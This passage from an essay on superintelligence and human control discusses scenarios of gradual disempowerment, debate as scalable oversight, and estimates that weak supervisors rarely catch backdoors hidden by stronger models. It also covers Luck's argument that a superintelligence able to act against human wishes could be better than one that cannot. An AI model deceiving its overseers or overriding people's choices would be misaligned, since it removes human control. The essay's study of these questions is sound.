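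Human-centric design offers little protection here, because every AI system could be doing what its user asked. The loan applicant might get a prompt, faithful explanation from a bank that no longer cared about small loans because it made nearly all its profits by lending to firms run by AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technology progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A long stall, or a crisis that frightened voters, could stop the process halfway. A slow loss also gives people time to notice and object. Workers won factory laws and trade unions during an earlier wave of automation, but factory owners still needed their labour then, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI would remove that need.

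People who own shares in AI companies would also keep an income without working, and anyone with a loyal AI adviser could ask it to warn them before they handed over too much. Neither solves the two banks' problem, since a loyal adviser might correctly tell each board that it can't afford to keep its clerks unless the other bank does too. Still, the last step is the least secure part of the argument, because the loss would be permanent only if nearly every country went the same way and none turned back while its people still had votes, property and an army. Step 3 is much easier to accept, at least for workers' bargaining power.

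### Judging with the help of other AI

AI might help people judge a superintelligence. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides which one has won. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

They compared debate with interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a weak checker questions a much more powerful prover that may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend must say whether the man swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. So after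 20 correct answers in a row, the man can be practically certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference.

Debate adds a second expert with a reason to find the first one's mistakes. Suppose an AI tells the bank's directors that a new policy will keep defaults under 5 per cent, and supports this with 1,000 calculations, too many for the directors to check. An opposing AI can point to a mistake in calculation 612, and the two can argue about smaller and smaller parts of it until the directors can check the disputed part themselves. Irving and his colleagues showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions that are probably much harder than those it could settle by checking a single written proof.

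Perfect play is a large assumption. A dishonest debater might build an argument so complicated that its opponent can tell something is wrong but can't find the mistake. Two copies of one model may also miss the same mistakes. Even if debate works, it might help people accept the right answer without understanding why it is right, just as the colour-blind man still can't tell which ball is red. Debate would therefore protect control better than understanding.

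The experiments are encouraging when the judge mainly lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, while two AI models that could read them argued for different answers. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The debaters could quote the story and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

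Debate helps less reliably when the judge is less able than the debaters, not just less informed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate consistently worked better than hearing from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on tasks where the judge wasn't missing any information, debate didn't consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

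*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems would succeed in supervising stronger ones. If the stronger system would win about ten of every eleven direct comparisons, the weaker one would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 per cent of the time when looking for a backdoor hidden in code. Both figures fall as the gap in ability widens. These are projections from games between models, and better methods may raise them, but they give little reason to expect people to supervise a superintelligence reliably through a chain of weaker AI systems.

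### Would a kind superintelligence still reduce autonomy?

Suppose the supervision problem disappeared because the superintelligence always treated people well. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that people would still be unfree. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
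3. Something dominates people if it can interfere in their choices in ways they don't control, even if it never does.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that power.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

This idea of freedom comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. In Sparrow's view, even a pet with a kind owner is not free.

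On Oshana's account of autonomy, people would lose their autonomy too. On Christman's account, someone could stay autonomous under a kind master, although people who knew their freedom depended on a machine's will might learn to want only what it was likely to allow.

One reply is that people could limit the machine's power and contest what it does. Central banks know more about interest rates than legislators, but legislators can change a bank's mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works because legislators are still capable enough to monitor and overrule the bank. If the gap in ability is the source of domination, better institutions can't end the domination, and a formal veto does little for people who can't use it in practice. That seems right for a superintelligence that runs the hospitals and the power grid, which people could hardly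 switch off without serious harm. It is less clear for one that can only answer questions, since Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence and power are different.

Luck replies that some domination may be good. A perfectly good God could also interfere at will, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that there is no God. For readers who don't mind that conclusion, Luck has another example, in which humanity grows decadent and decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. In one future, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests lets this happen. In another, a superintelligence that can act against them intervenes. The second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

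The example doesn't fully support Luck's argument, because it concerns harm to others, which police and courts already try to prevent. It doesn't follow that a guardian should have power over whether someone starts a delivery business. Luck also compares the guardian to parents, who can't care for their children without some power over them. But children grow up and leave, and people might never outgrow a superintelligence. Luck accepts that children differ from adults in important ways and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of guardian.

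Niko Kolodny thinks political philosophers should focus on a related evil instead of domination. His main concern is people being set below other people. Pettit (2026) responds to him in *Domination and Subordination*. If Kolodny is right, it is uncertain whether a machine could commit this wrong, although the people who owned the machine certainly could.

Finally, welfare may matter more than freedom from domination. About 60 million people die each year, so a superintelligence that prevented one death in ten would save 6 million lives a year. Death also ends a person's autonomy, and to someone with a fatal illness, a cure would probably matter more than Sparrow's objection. But people who accept a master in exchange for a cure may be unable to reverse that choice later, and would have to trust it to stay kind.

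### What each remedy assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving AI agents fiduciary duties, like those of a lawyer to a client. An agent would have to put its principal's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest and keep the principal well enough informed to give real consent. It would also have to take reasonable care toward the public and not lie. These duties would suit a superintelligence better than approval of each decision, because clients often know far less than their lawyers. But the proposal assumes that somebody could detect a breach and act on it, as a client can by suing and calling another lawyer as a witness. With a superintelligence, that somebody would probably have to be another AI.

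The bank's agent would also owe its loyalty to the bank, and would owe the applicant only honesty and reasonable care. Loyalty would not stop the competition between banks either. For that wider problem, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving every citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power, so that only that citizen could activate the share or lease it out. Citizens could withhold their computing power much as workers can withhold their labour. This is one of the few proposals that would directly replace the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, but it would work only if a government that no longer needed its citizens let them keep the keys.

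In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced a different aim, which he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that stays within set limits, works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and always serves people. Microsoft's draft code of conduct has the same purpose. A system that was superhuman only at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence as defined here. Much of the plan's appeal is that such a limited system would leave most human roles alone. The plan assumes that limited systems can deliver most of the benefits, and that companies that accept limits can survive competition from companies that don't.

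Governments could instead limit what anyone may delegate to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a person should approve any severe or escalating attack, but that commanders need not approve every minor military action, since they would soon be clicking "accept" by reflex. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. Such rules depend on people being able to tell in advance which decisions are serious, and on every serious competitor being bound by them. They may also work only for a while. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricting what a superintelligence can do is at best a temporary measure, and that its designers must also make it not want to cause harm.

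Sparrow's argument supports not building superintelligence at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. A ban is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require people to control or trust a superintelligence. But governments would have to detect and stop secret projects, and while the ban lasted everyone would have to go without any cures a superintelligence might have found.

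Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to a pause. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and hope this will later allow slow, internationally supervised development of superintelligence. Their plan depends on rivals being able to see what is happening in each other's data centres, and on sabotage not starting a war. Neither deterrence nor a ban would help the bank's clerks much, since the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs only ordinary improvements in AI.
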